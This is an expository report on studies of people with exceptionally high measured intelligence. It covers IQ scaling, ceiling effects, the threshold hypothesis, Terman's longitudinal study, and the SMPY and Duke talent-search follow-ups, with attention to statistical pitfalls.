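# Exceptional Intelligence and Real-World Impact: What Studies of the Most Able People Show

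## What the question means and how extreme ability is measured

Intelligence tests rank people by how well they reason, learn and solve problems, and very few people score far above everyone else. For about a century psychologists have sought them out, mostly as children, and recorded what they went on to do. Schools want to know how to teach them. A broader question is how much of what happens in the world depends on exceptional minds.

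People with the highest test scores do not hold most positions of power, and most of them work in ordinary professional jobs. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *Jensen on g and genius* (2012), Arthur Jensen, a psychologist known for his work on intelligence testing, said that most people with very high IQs have no outstanding creative achievements. But people with the highest scores are greatly overrepresented in science and invention. *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review of fifty years of research, describes 320 Americans who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. Over the next three decades, 44% earned a doctorate, compared with under 2% of the population, and 15% secured a patent, compared with about 1%.

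Whether those facts clash depends on what the tests measure and on what one expected of the people who did best on them.

### IQ and rarity

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists attribute this pattern to a general ability called *g*. Jensen described *g* as a distillate of what all cognitive tests have in common, and compared a good IQ test to a clinical thermometer, which would be less useful if it mixed temperature with blood count. Lubinski and Benbow place three more specific abilities around *g*: mathematical, spatial and verbal. Two people with the same IQ can differ widely in all three.

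An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. The test's publisher gives the test to a large sample of people at each age, sets the average at 100, and converts each person's answers into a distance from that average. This distance is measured in standard deviations (SDs), and about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. On most current tests, one SD is 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above the average for a person's age. Because publishers fit the scores to a bell curve, anyone can calculate how rare a given score should be.

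| IQ (SD 15) | SDs above average | Rarity | Expected number in a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.33 | 1 in 11 | 91,000 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 22,800 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1,350 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 32 |
| 180 | 5.33 | about 1 in 20 million | 0.05 |

The number of people above a given score falls faster at higher scores. Raising the cut-off from 130 to 145 shrinks the group by a factor of 17, and raising it from 145 to 160 shrinks it by a factor of 43. Most people above any such cut-off therefore score only slightly above it. Of those in the top 1%, who score about 135 or more, roughly one in seven reaches 145. In this report, "top tail" means the small group at the extreme upper end of measured ability, but the term covers very different groups, from the top 1% to the top 1 in 10,000 and beyond.

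Some tests, including many older ones, set the SD at 16 points instead of 15. This makes little difference to scores near the average but more to scores at the top. The top 1 in 10,000 begins 3.72 SDs above the average, which is about 156 on a scale with SD 15 and about 160 on one with SD 16. An IQ of 160 reported without the SD could therefore mean a score reached by 1 in 31,600 people or by 1 in 11,300.

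An IQ score is a rank, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. *Hive Mind*, a book on intelligence and nations, asks the reader to imagine working out which of a hundred computers are faster without knowing any of their processor speeds. One could rank them by how many of the same jobs each finished, and the ranking might be sound, but it would not give any computer's speed. IQ similarly has no zero point, and nobody has shown that the 15 points between 100 and 115 represent the same amount of anything as the 15 between 145 and 160. The ranking is also relative to one population at one time. Scores worldwide have risen substantially over the decades, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so publishers have to collect new norms regularly, as the open textbook chapter *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient* explains. A scale made of human ranks also cannot place a machine more able than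 every human.

### Where the tests run out

A child who answers nearly every question on a test correctly is at least as able as the test can measure, but the examiner learns little about how much further she could have gone. Psychologists call this the ceiling effect. Rosen's *What is Above-Grade-Level Testing?* compares it to ten adults standing in a room with a four-foot ceiling. They all have to crouch, so an observer cannot tell who is four foot nine and who is six foot two.

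The usual remedy is above-level testing, which means giving a gifted child a test designed and normed for an older population (Warne, 2012, *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*). The American psychologist Leta Hollingworth pioneered it, according to *Leta Hollingworth's Contributions to Above-Level Testing of the Gifted* (Stanley, 1990). One boy she studied, known as Child E, had a measured IQ of 187. According to the Davidson Institute's *Discovering Highly Gifted Students*, he handled even the adult questions so easily that Hollingworth thought 187 was an underestimate, and she then gave him college-level tests, including one that Columbia University used for admission.

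His 187 does not belong in the table above, though. Testers of that period added up the months of "mental age" a child earned and divided the total by the child's real age, so an eight-year-old with an IQ of 187 performed like an average fifteen-year-old. That is remarkable, but it is not the same as ranking beyond 1 in 20 million. Many of the very high childhood IQs in older books are ratios of this kind.

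The modern version of Hollingworth's method uses the SAT, the American university entrance examination, which most people take at 17 or 18. Since the 1970s, university-run talent searches have given it to children of 12 or 13. According to Lubinski and Benbow, before the test was rescaled in the mid-1990s, a 13-year-old needed 500 in mathematics or 430 in the verbal part to rank in the top 1 in 200, and 700 or 630 to rank in the top 1 in 10,000. The two mathematics thresholds are 200 points apart, whereas an ordinary school test would not have separated children at these levels. Nearly all of these children would have scored near the top of the scale if they had waited until 17 to take the SAT, and some reached the top even before 13.

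Children qualified for the "1 in 10,000" samples by reaching the cut-off in either mathematical or verbal reasoning, and some with extraordinary mathematics scores had verbal scores near the cut-off for the top 1%. Everyone in these samples had at least one extreme ability, but their other abilities varied, so a ranking by general ability alone would have selected a somewhat different group.

Scores from the 160s to 210 on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children call for caution, because they rest on the shape of the bell curve and on hardly any actual children. The test, now in its fifth edition (WISC-V), is a standard one for ages 6 to 16. It consists of short subtests, each with an average of 10 and an SD of 3. Subtest scores ordinarily stop at 19, three SDs above the average (Pearson, *WISC-V Interpretive Report*). In 2019 the publisher issued extended norms that raise the maximum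 to 28 for subtests and 210 for overall scores. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) explain the method in *Extended Norms*. The norm sample contained 2,200 children, of whom 16 had any composite score of 150 or more. To check the new norms, the team used a group of 108 highly gifted children, whose highest full-scale IQ was 162.

The conversion tables in the same report illustrate the problem. For a child who has just turned nine, a raw score of 27 on Matrix Reasoning, a subtest of visual patterns, converts to a score of 19, 28 converts to 21, and 29 converts to 23. One more raw point, which could come from a lucky guess, raises her score by two-thirds of an SD. On Figure Weights, another subtest, the lowest raw score that converts to 19 is only four points below the maximum.

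Scores also contain ordinary measurement error. A sample *WISC-V Score Report* for a child with an IQ of 97 gives a 95% confidence interval of 91 to 103. If the test were as precise at 145, the interval would run from 139 to 151, or from about 1 in 215 people to about 1 in 3,000. It is probably less precise there, since few questions are hard enough to separate people at that level. People whom researchers select for an extreme score also tend to score closer to the average on a second test, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

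Lubinski and Benbow emphasize the claim that the top 1% contains over a third of the whole range of human ability. If scores run from 40 to 200, for example, 65 of those 160 points lie above 135. But the fraction depends heavily on where one thinks the scale ends, which nobody can measure well. It is safer to claim that people within the top 1% differ a good deal from one another and that an above-level test can detect those differences. A score above 160 is best read as higher than the test can rank.

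### What "proportionate" could mean

If nobody can be twice as intelligent as anybody else, impact "in proportion to" intelligence cannot mean that twice the intelligence brings twice the impact. People who use the phrase could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that expected impact keeps rising with ability, so a large group from the top 1 in 10,000 will achieve more on average than a large group from around the top 1 in 100. This could be true even if many people in the rarer group achieved little and the average gain was too small to notice without statistics.

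Another possible claim is that impact rises as steeply at the top of the ability range as it does elsewhere, so that moving from an IQ of 145 to 160 adds as much to impact as moving from 100 to 115. This is a claim about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people achieve for each further increase in cognitive ability, other things equal. But intelligence has no natural unit, so treating those two steps as equal is a convention. A researcher who counted each tenfold increase in rarity as one step, or who measured income gains in percentages instead of dollars, could draw a different curve for the same people.

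The strongest claim is that the top tail accounts for a large share of all impact. This can be false even when the returns to ability are steep, because the top tail contains so few people. A group's share of an outcome equals its share of the population multiplied by its over-representation ratio, which is the group's rate of the outcome divided by the rate in the whole population (the base rate). In the patent example that opened this section, a rate of 15% against a base rate of 1% gives a ratio of 15. But the group is only one ten-thousandth of the population, so it would make up 0.15% of all patent holders, or about one in 670. Even if everyone in the group held a patent, they would make up only 1%.

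Counting patent holders ignores how many patents each person holds and how much each patent is worth. One person in a similar sample from Duke University held 43, and a single patent can be worth more than thousands of others together. When a few cases hold most of the total, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, a tiny share of people could in principle own a large share of the value. A count of patent holders cannot show whether the most able people produce those few cases.

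### Which outcomes, and from which end

Researchers also have to choose outcomes by which to measure "impact". Credentials such as doctorates are the easiest to collect, followed by income. For creative work, researchers usually use publications and patents. Eminence requires somebody's judgement, and standards vary. In one study that Lubinski and Benbow describe, researchers deemed 12% of 677 intellectually precocious people eminent by age 50, clearly a more generous standard than a historian would apply. The follow-up studies provide the least evidence about power, meaning control over a large company or a government, which is the outcome closest to "running the world".

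The United States has roughly 260 million adults and, at any moment, 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, or about 1 for every 520,000 adults. If extremely able people were a hundred times as likely as others to hold such a post, a sample of 320 of them would contain, on average, 0.06 chief executives. Finding none in the sample would therefore not rule out a hundredfold advantage.

Lubinski and Benbow argue that to detect differences within the top 1%, a study needs a test hard enough to separate people at that level, a large sample, decades of follow-up, and outcomes rare enough to distinguish extraordinary careers from very good ones. If researchers asked only whether gifted children finished university, they would find that nearly all of them had, and might wrongly conclude that ability beyond a certain point made no difference.

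Studies also differ in direction. Prospective studies select people early, usually by a test score, and follow them forward to see how often people with high ability reach a given outcome. Retrospective studies start with successful adults and look back at their earlier lives or scores to see how often people who reached that outcome had high ability. These two frequencies can differ greatly, just as almost all professional basketball players are tall but hardly any tall people play professionally.

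Another weakness of looking back is that the old scores may be worthless. People arguing about genius constantly cite a story that the physicist Richard Feynman had an IQ of about 125. When an interviewer raised it, Jensen said that he did not take such anecdotes at all seriously and that they were often fictitious. He had once given a Nobel laureate a proper test, and although this is only one case, the man's score was exceptionally high even compared with those of adults selected as children for IQs of 140 or more.

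### The threshold hypothesis

The threshold hypothesis is the popular idea that above some level of ability, often put near IQ 120, more ability adds nothing to achievement. If it were true, there would be little point in measuring extreme ability so precisely.

The threshold hypothesis began as a narrower claim about creativity tests, in which people might have to think of as many uses as they can for a newspaper. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a high IQ was almost necessary for doing well on such tests, but not sufficient. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) describes how later researchers turned this into the threshold hypothesis, a separate idea that Guilford did not advocate. If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, a plot of creativity against IQ fills a triangle, because people with low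 IQs all score low on creativity while people with high IQs score anywhere from low to high. Average creativity can then keep rising across the whole range of IQ. The threshold hypothesis requires the average to rise until an IQ of about 120 (1.33 SDs above the mean) and then level off, or at least rise more slowly. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the findings as mixed.

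Jensen described a "threshold property" of IQ, which he placed between 1.5 and 2 SDs above the average, or about 122 to 130. He meant a floor below which few if any people become known for major intellectual or artistic work. This is easily confused with the claim that extra IQ points stop helping above the threshold, which does not follow from it.

Malcolm Gladwell popularized the hypothesis in his 2008 bestseller *Outliers* and extended it from creativity tests to success in life. He claims that IQ and success are correlated only up to an IQ of about 120, after which additional points bring no measurable real-world advantage. According to LitCharts' summary, *The Trouble with Geniuses, Part 1*, a person with an IQ of 125 is as likely to win a Nobel prize as one with 170, and the comparison is again with basketball, where a player has to be tall enough but extra inches do not necessarily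 make a better player.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* calls the idea of an ability threshold "alluring" because it supposes that most people are capable of great creativity. Strictly applied, a threshold at IQ 120 would admit about one person in eleven, or some 30 million Americans. Many students in every large secondary school reach that level, and ability beyond it would make no difference to expected impact, even for someone at the level of 1 in 10,000.

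## What became of children chosen for very high IQ

The longest study of what becomes of children with very high IQ scores began in California in 1921. Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist, had adapted a French intelligence test for American schools and called it the Stanford-Binet. He wanted to know what gifted children were like and what kind of adults they became. Many educators of the time thought precocious children were frail and would burn out early, and Terman meant to prove them wrong. He also had a political purpose. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), he supported eugenics and believed the brightest children were born leaders. He named the project Genetic Studies of Genius, and his successors were still sending questionnaires to the surviving participants almost eighty years after it began.

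### How Terman found the children

Terman could not afford to test every pupil in the state, so he relied on teachers to nominate candidates. According to Terman and Oden's *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (1947), each teacher in grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest child from the year before. These children took a group test, the promising ones took a short Stanford-Binet, and those who still did well took the full version. The cut-off was an IQ of 140, though Terman admitted 62 children who scored between 135 and 139. Most were siblings of children already in the study, or older pupils for whom the test was too easy. High-school students took a different test and had to score in the top 1%. The search covered about a quarter of a million pupils and found 1,470 children who were admitted. With 58 siblings added later, the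 group included 857 boys and 671 girls.

Terman's assistants tested every pupil in three schools to see how many children the teachers had missed. The nominations had included close to 90% of those who could have qualified. The youngest child in a class was slightly more likely to qualify than the child the teacher thought brightest, because teachers judged by schoolwork and forgot to allow for age.

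Terman's choice of where to look caused bigger omissions. He searched mainly in cities, and nobody searched the schools that only Chinese and Japanese children attended. According to Stanford Magazine, the whole group included two African Americans, six Japanese Americans and one American Indian. In the main part of the sample, 81% of fathers worked in the professions, in business or in semiprofessional jobs, and the average home had 328 books. Terman never set up a comparison group of children with ordinary scores from similar homes, so any comparison between his participants and the general public is partly a comparison between comfortable families and everyone else.

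Terman also helped some of the children he was studying. When 14-year-old Edward Dmytryk ran away from a violent father, Terman wrote to the juvenile authorities on his behalf. Dmytryk went to a good foster home and later directed *The Caine Mutiny*. Stanford Magazine reports that Terman also wrote many letters of recommendation mentioning the study and helped several participants get into Stanford and other universities. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women later said that being in the study had changed their lives, in some cases for the worse. Nobody knows how much Terman's help added to the group's success, but it probably made the results look better than they otherwise would have.

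### The men at fifty

In 1960 Melita Oden, who had worked with Terman since the 1930s, surveyed the participants again, when most were close to fifty. *The Fulfillment of Promise* (Oden, 1968) reports the results and gives the fullest picture of the group in midlife.

Seventy-one per cent of the men had graduated from college and 40% had a graduate degree. According to Stanford Magazine, the men and women together earned bachelor's degrees at ten times the national rate for their generation. Of the 738 men in full-time work, 47% were in the professions and 40% were managers, officials or semiprofessionals. Law was the most common occupation, with 77 men, followed by engineering with 56 and university teaching with 54. The remaining 100 men, about one in seven, worked in shops, offices, skilled trades, farming or semiskilled jobs. An earlier report in Time listed a fox farmer, a rare-stamp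 dealer and a policeman among them.

The men were well paid. In 1954 those in white-collar jobs had a median salary of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally. By 1959 the median for all the men who reported their earnings to Oden was $13,464, but individual earnings ranged from around $5,000 to more than $300,000. Income was a poor measure of distinction, since about a quarter of the most distinguished men taught at colleges and universities, where pay was below the group's median.

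The men had published about 2,500 articles and papers and more than 200 books and monographs, and held at least 350 patents. Three belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, 46 were listed in *Who's Who in America*, and 81 were listed in *American Men of Science*. The participants included the physiologist Ancel Keys, who linked cholesterol to heart disease, and Norris Bradbury, who ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

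Fewer of them held positions of power. Thirty-one men, or 4% of those employed, were executives at or near the top of a company. Two were ambassadors, one headed a federal department just below cabinet level, and another held high elected office in a state government. At least three had been mayors, and one had run for the US Senate and lost. This is far more than chance would produce among fewer than 900 men, although none became a national leader.

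None of Terman's participants became an undisputed genius, as the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton points out in an excerpt from his book *The Genius Checklist* that appeared in Nautilus. None won a Nobel prize, while two children whom Terman had tested and turned away did. But the sample was too small for the lack of a laureate to be surprising. Roughly 27 million Americans were born in the decade from 1905, as were most of the participants, so the top 0.5% of that generation by IQ held about 135,000 people. Suppose that 50 of them won Nobel prizes and nobody else in their generation did. A random sample of 1,528 people from the top 0.5%, the same size as Terman's group, would include only 0.6 laureates on average.

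### The most and the least successful

Oden compared the 100 most successful men with the 100 least successful. Simonton reports that their IQs did not differ substantially. The less successful men were much less likely to have finished college or earned a professional degree, and much more likely to be in jobs that required no higher education. Simonton concludes that intelligence was "not a determining factor" in which men succeeded.

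The more and less successful men differed in other ways. In a similar comparison in the 1940s, the successful men had received higher ratings for perseverance, self-confidence and working towards definite goals from their parents, their wives and themselves. The successful men were also more likely to have grown up with college-educated fathers. Oden found no evidence that the men with fewer achievements were less able. Some had lacked opportunities or been ill, and others had chosen a simpler and less competitive life. Scores on a difficult adult test fit her view, since the 146 participants of both sexes who had stopped at high school had the same average as a group of advanced graduate students at a leading university.

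This is good evidence that high intelligence is not enough, but it does little to show that intelligence does not matter, because Terman had already removed nearly everyone who lacked it. A correlation weakens when researchers study only a narrow band of people, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

By a rough calculation, the correlation between IQ and career success is much weaker within a group chosen for high IQ. Suppose it were 0.5 across the whole population, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That would be strong by the standards of psychology. IQ varies only about three-tenths as much among people in the top 0.5% as it does in the population, so the correlation within that group would fall to about 0.17. If one then compared the 100 most and 100 least successful of some 750 men, their average IQs would differ by less than 3 points. The gap might be twice that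 on the old Stanford-Binet, which spread out high scores more than a modern test does. So a strong link between IQ and success in the whole population would produce much the same result as the one Simonton describes.

Terman could not test the claim that IQ is irrelevant because he had no comparison group of people who were not selected for IQ. Ideally, such a group would come from similar families.

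### Lifetime earnings

A more sensitive approach is to use every participant instead of only the extremes, and to follow earnings over a whole career. The economist Miriam Gensowski did this for 595 of the men and 422 of the women in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* (2014). She reconstructed each person's earnings from age 18 to 75 in 2010 dollars and estimated how they varied with IQ, education and personality, allowing for family background and early health.

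Even in this group, men with higher IQs earned more, partly because they stayed in education longer. Among men with similar education, those with an IQ one standard deviation higher (about 11 points here) earned roughly $160,000 more over a lifetime, about 5% of the men's average of $3.4 million. The estimate is imprecise because it is statistically significant when Gensowski pools all the men, but not when she analyzes those with and without postgraduate degrees separately.

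Personality made a larger difference. Among men with at most a bachelor's degree, one standard deviation more conscientiousness, meaning persistence and steady work, was associated with about $233,000 more in lifetime earnings. Among men with a postgraduate degree, the figure was $572,000. Extraversion had effects of similar size, while agreeable men tended to earn less, especially if they were highly educated. These differences emerged only after age 30, so a study that stopped when the men were in their twenties would have missed them. *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings* (Gensowski, 2018), the later journal version, reports that the differences were largest between ages 40 and 60.

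Terman chose the participants for IQ and not for personality, so they varied much less in IQ than other people do, but about as much in conscientiousness. The effects of one SD of each are therefore not directly comparable, and they don't show that conscientiousness matters several times as much as intelligence. Gensowski also capped earnings at the 97th percentile to keep a few very rich people from determining the results. That is sensible for estimating a typical effect, but it leaves open whether the ablest men were more likely to make the few enormous fortunes.

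### The women

The girls had almost the same childhood scores as the boys. Among those who took the Stanford-Binet, girls averaged 150.4 and boys 151.5, and the three highest scores in the study all belonged to girls. Nearly as many women as men finished college, but Oden's figures for 1960 show that their careers were very different.

| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 71% | 67% |
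| Graduate degree | 40% | 24% |
| PhD or similar doctorate | 87 people | 20 people |
| In full-time work | 97% | 42% |
| Median earnings in full-time work, 1959 | $13,464 | $6,424 |
| Entries in *Who's Who in America* | 46 | 2 |
| Entries in *American Men of Science* | 81 | 12 |

Of the 253 women in full-time work, 58 taught in elementary or secondary schools and 54 did secretarial, bookkeeping or similar office work. Six were physicians and two were lawyers. Among all the women, 45% were housewives with no outside job. Marriage made the biggest difference to whether women worked full-time, as 88% of single women did, against 32% of married women. Oden counted about 30 women with outstanding careers, including a metallurgist, a prize-winning poet and a microbiologist honoured for her work on polio. Only five of them had children of their own.

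Oden wrote that custom and social bias limited women's opportunities outside the home. She added that most of the women showed little discontent and no strong drive for a career, although it is hard to know how much their ambitions had adapted to those limits. Gensowski found that women with postgraduate degrees were less likely to marry and so had less income through a husband. Among these women, a higher IQ went with lower family earnings and had almost no effect on their own earnings.

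The study's clearest result is probably that an IQ of 150 brought women born around 1910 much less public achievement than it brought men. *Who's Who in America* listed 46 of the men but only two of the women. Differences in childhood IQ cannot explain this gap, because Terman chose both sexes by the same tests from the same schools and often the same families.

### Above 180

In 1984 the psychologist David Henry Feldman followed up the 26 participants in Terman's study who had scored 180 or more. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* records that he compared them with 26 others drawn at random from the group. He concluded that the extra points had made little difference and that such scores did not indicate genius in the ordinary sense of the word. If returns to intelligence kept rising, the highest scorers should have stood out even within Terman's group.

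With only 26 people in each group, however, Feldman could have detected only very large differences. If 10% of ordinary participants and 20% of those above 180 had distinguished careers, the groups would contain about two or three such people and five, respectively. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small.

The scores also need converting to a modern scale. On a bell curve with an SD of 16, only about one person in 3.5 million reaches 180, so a search of a quarter of a million pupils would be expected to find nobody. Terman found 26 because scores on his test were ratios of mental age to real age, not ranks. Twenty-six in a quarter of a million is about 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a modern IQ in the high 150s. Feldman was in effect comparing people at about that level with people from the top 0.5%, a much smaller difference than that between modern IQs of 180 and 150.

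Leta Hollingworth, the pioneer of above-level testing, searched around New York for more than two decades and found twelve children who scored above 180. Her book describes each in detail, and her husband prepared it for publication after her death in 1939. Most of the twelve were then under thirty, so the book covers their childhoods much better than their careers. Child E, the boy with the measured IQ of 187, entered college at twelve and became a clergyman and church historian. Others did brilliantly at university, while some were lonely or bored at school and lost interest in it. Hollingworth came to think that an IQ of about 125 to 155 was best for leadership and friendship, because children far above that range had trouble finding anyone who shared their interests. This is a plausible reason why the highest scorers might not lead, but twelve children are too few to show how common the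 problem was, and some came to her because adults had already noticed them.

### Four famous lives

Arguments about extreme intelligence often rely on a few famous people. A single example can disprove the claim that extraordinary ability always leads to achievement, or that it never does. But famous examples can't show how often it does, because these people are known for how their lives turned out, and hardly anyone writes about gifted children who became competent engineers.

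William James Sidis, born in 1898, is the standard example of wasted promise. He entered Harvard at 11 and lectured to its mathematical club on four-dimensional geometry the same academic year. After teaching briefly and unhappily at a university, he left academic life, took routine clerical jobs, and wrote a book about collecting streetcar transfer tickets. When *The New Yorker* published a mocking profile of him in 1937, he sued for invasion of privacy and lost. His early entry to Harvard is documented, but no test record has been found to support his supposed IQ of 250 to 300. That figure comes from a book published in 1946, two years after his death, whose author got it from Sidis's sister. Sidis's father publicized him as proof of his own educational theories, and newspapers pursued him from childhood, so his upbringing may have shaped his life as much as his intelligence did.

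Christopher Langan, born in 1952, grew up poor, left college without a degree and worked for years as a bouncer on Long Island. He has developed a theory of the universe that has had little influence on academic philosophy or science. Malcolm Gladwell tells his story in *Outliers* to argue that talent needs support from family and institutions. The press has put Langan's IQ at between 195 and 210. There is more evidence for this figure than for Sidis's, because Langan did take tests. But one of them was a take-home puzzle test whose norms came from volunteers, and no standard test can rank anybody at that level. Langan is evidently very able, but nobody can say whether he is one in a thousand or one in a million.

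John von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903, has no IQ score on record. The scores attributed to him are guesses based on his achievements, so using them to explain those achievements is circular. He gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis, helped found game theory, described the design that most later computers drew on, and worked on the atomic bomb. Colleagues who were among the best scientists of the century said he thought faster than any of them. He was also a banker's son with private tutors, and he worked at the centre of several fields when they were new.

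Terence Tao, born in Australia in 1975, scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematical part of the SAT when he was eight, 60 points above the cutoff for the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13. Figures of 220 or 230 for his IQ are extrapolations beyond any test's norms, but the SAT score comes from a standard examination. He won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 13, became a full professor at 24 and received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at 31. Of the four, only Tao has an extreme score on a standard test taken before the achievements it is supposed to explain.

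## Whether differences within the top one per cent still matter

Terence Tao was unusually young when he took the SAT, but many other children also took it years early. Psychologists have followed several thousand high scorers from the American talent searches into adulthood. Their careers offer the best evidence on whether higher scorers within the top 1% achieve more than the rest of that group, a question Terman's study could not settle.

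### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. He wanted to help the children as well as study them, and according to a feature in Nature (2016) he promised his graduate students "no more dry bones methodology". Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski now direct the study at Vanderbilt University.

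In a talent search, schools give pupils ordinary standardized tests, and those who score in the top 3% may take the SAT. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that more than 200,000 young Americans a year were doing so by the mid-2000s. Children who score at least as well as the average college-bound high-school senior can attend a summer programme, where they typically finish a full high-school course in three weeks.

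SMPY follows five cohorts with more than 5,000 members in all, according to Lubinski and Benbow's review, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*. The two oldest are made up of children who scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning in the 1970s. The third, from 1980 to 1983, was limited to those who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. The team later added another cohort of talent-search children and, in 1992, one of graduate students in leading American science and engineering programmes.

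The claim that the third cohort had an average IQ of more than 180 comes from *Top 1 in 10,000*, in which Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) estimated the average at 186. They assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 marked the start of the top 1%, or 2.32 SDs above the population average. They then measured how far each child scored above 800, in SDs of the talent-search children, and added the result to 2.32. But the talent-search children were already a narrow band at the top, so one SD among them is much smaller than one SD in the population.

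The estimated IQ of 186 cannot be right as a measure of rarity. On the researchers' scale, which has a standard deviation of 16, only about one person in 26 million has an IQ that high, and the whole United States would have had about nine such people. On a bell curve, the average IQ of the top 1 in 10,000 is about 163. This problem doesn't affect the SAT scores, which the researchers used to compare the children.

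### Looking for a threshold

A study that fails any of Lubinski and Benbow's four conditions (a hard enough test, a large sample, rare outcomes and a long follow-up) will tend to find no difference within the top 1% even if there is one. Feldman's sample was too small, for example. If researchers stop following participants at age 23, hardly anyone has had time to get a patent or tenure (a permanent university post).

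The central test that meets these conditions is by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*. They followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls, all in the top 1%, for 20 years to see whether their scores before age 13 predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure. By age 33, the quarter with the highest mathematics scores had earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science than the lowest quarter. They also had more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 top-ranked American universities. That same year, Muller and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues cited the comparison between the top and bottom quarters as directly contradicting that claim.

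The team later repeated the test with 2,329 participants, divided into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal SAT scores. *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (Kell and Lubinski, 2014) gives the average score in each quarter as 858, 966, 1,056 and 1,231. More than 25 years after the children took the SAT, the researchers compared five outcomes: a doctorate, a scientific or technical publication, a literary publication, a patent, and an income in the top 5% of the country. The top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on all five, with odds ratios from 2.31 to 4.97, and all the differences were statistically significant.

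An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups, where the odds are the number who succeed divided by the number who do not. It usually sounds larger than the difference in rates. Suppose that 5% of the bottom quarter achieved some outcome. An odds ratio of 2.31 would mean that 11% of the top quarter achieved it, and an odds ratio of 4.97 would mean 21%. Either is a large advantage, but around four-fifths or more of the top quarter would still not have achieved the outcome.

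Everyone in the bottom quarter had an IQ far above 120. If extra ability made no difference beyond that point, the odds ratios should all have been close to 1. The true advantage may also be somewhat larger than measured, because the researchers ranked the children by a single sitting of one test, and luck on the day put some of them in the wrong quarter.

Universities select students partly by test scores, so high scorers might earn more doctorates partly because they get into better universities and benefit from the name. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* covers 1,586 people in the top 1%, grouped by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that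 the pattern also holds after allowing for the quality of the university. Patent offices don't consider SAT scores, so admissions can't be the whole explanation.

Choice of field probably explains a little more. Children with extraordinary mathematics scores tend to enter science and engineering, where people file patents. In the top 1-in-10,000 cohort, 19% of those who qualified through mathematics had a patent by their mid-thirties, compared with 14.5% of the whole cohort. But the top quarter also had an advantage in literary publications and income, which have little to do with engineering. The popular version of the threshold hypothesis is wrong for outcomes like these.

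### One in ten thousand

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) describes what 320 members of the third cohort had done by about age 38. To check whether this group was a fluke, Duke University's Talent Identification Program searched its own records for children who had reached the same cut-offs and found 259. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) reports their outcomes by age 40.

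| Outcome | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate (including law and medicine) | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-10 university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at any college or university | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| At least one book | 3% | 2% |

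The Duke group did less well on most measures but better on publications, and both groups were far above the general population. The replication used different children, but the SMPY researchers worked on it with their Duke colleagues, according to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, so the team was not independent.

About 9% of the Duke group held a patent, about nine times the roughly 1% rate among American adults. That is about 23 of its 259 members, where one would expect two or three among the same number of ordinary adults. Still, 91% of the group held no patent, 63% had no doctorate and more than 92% did not have tenure. Exceptional children are clearly unusually likely to become inventors, but any particular one probably will not.

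The feature in Nature goes further and describes the precociously gifted as having more influence than the rest of society. That may be fair per person, but these counts do not support it as a claim about total influence. Even if everyone in the top 1% were nine times as likely as the average adult to hold a patent, they would make up only 9% of patent holders.

Most people in the third cohort had good professional jobs. Kell and colleagues list physicians in private practice, corporate lawyers, senior software engineers and assistant professors of surgery. Two people were vice presidents of Fortune 500 companies, 14 had founded companies, and one advised an American president on national policy. The list also includes a gunnery sergeant in the Marines and a regional director of a chauffeur service. Among the 225 who reported their income at about age 33, the median was $80,000, and incomes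 ranged from $1,200 to $1.4 million.

A few people produced much of the group's output. One put on 500 musical productions, more than half of the total. Seven people received over three-quarters of the roughly $26 million in grant money, and one of them received $9 million. The group's average for grants or productions is therefore a poor guide to what a typical member achieved.

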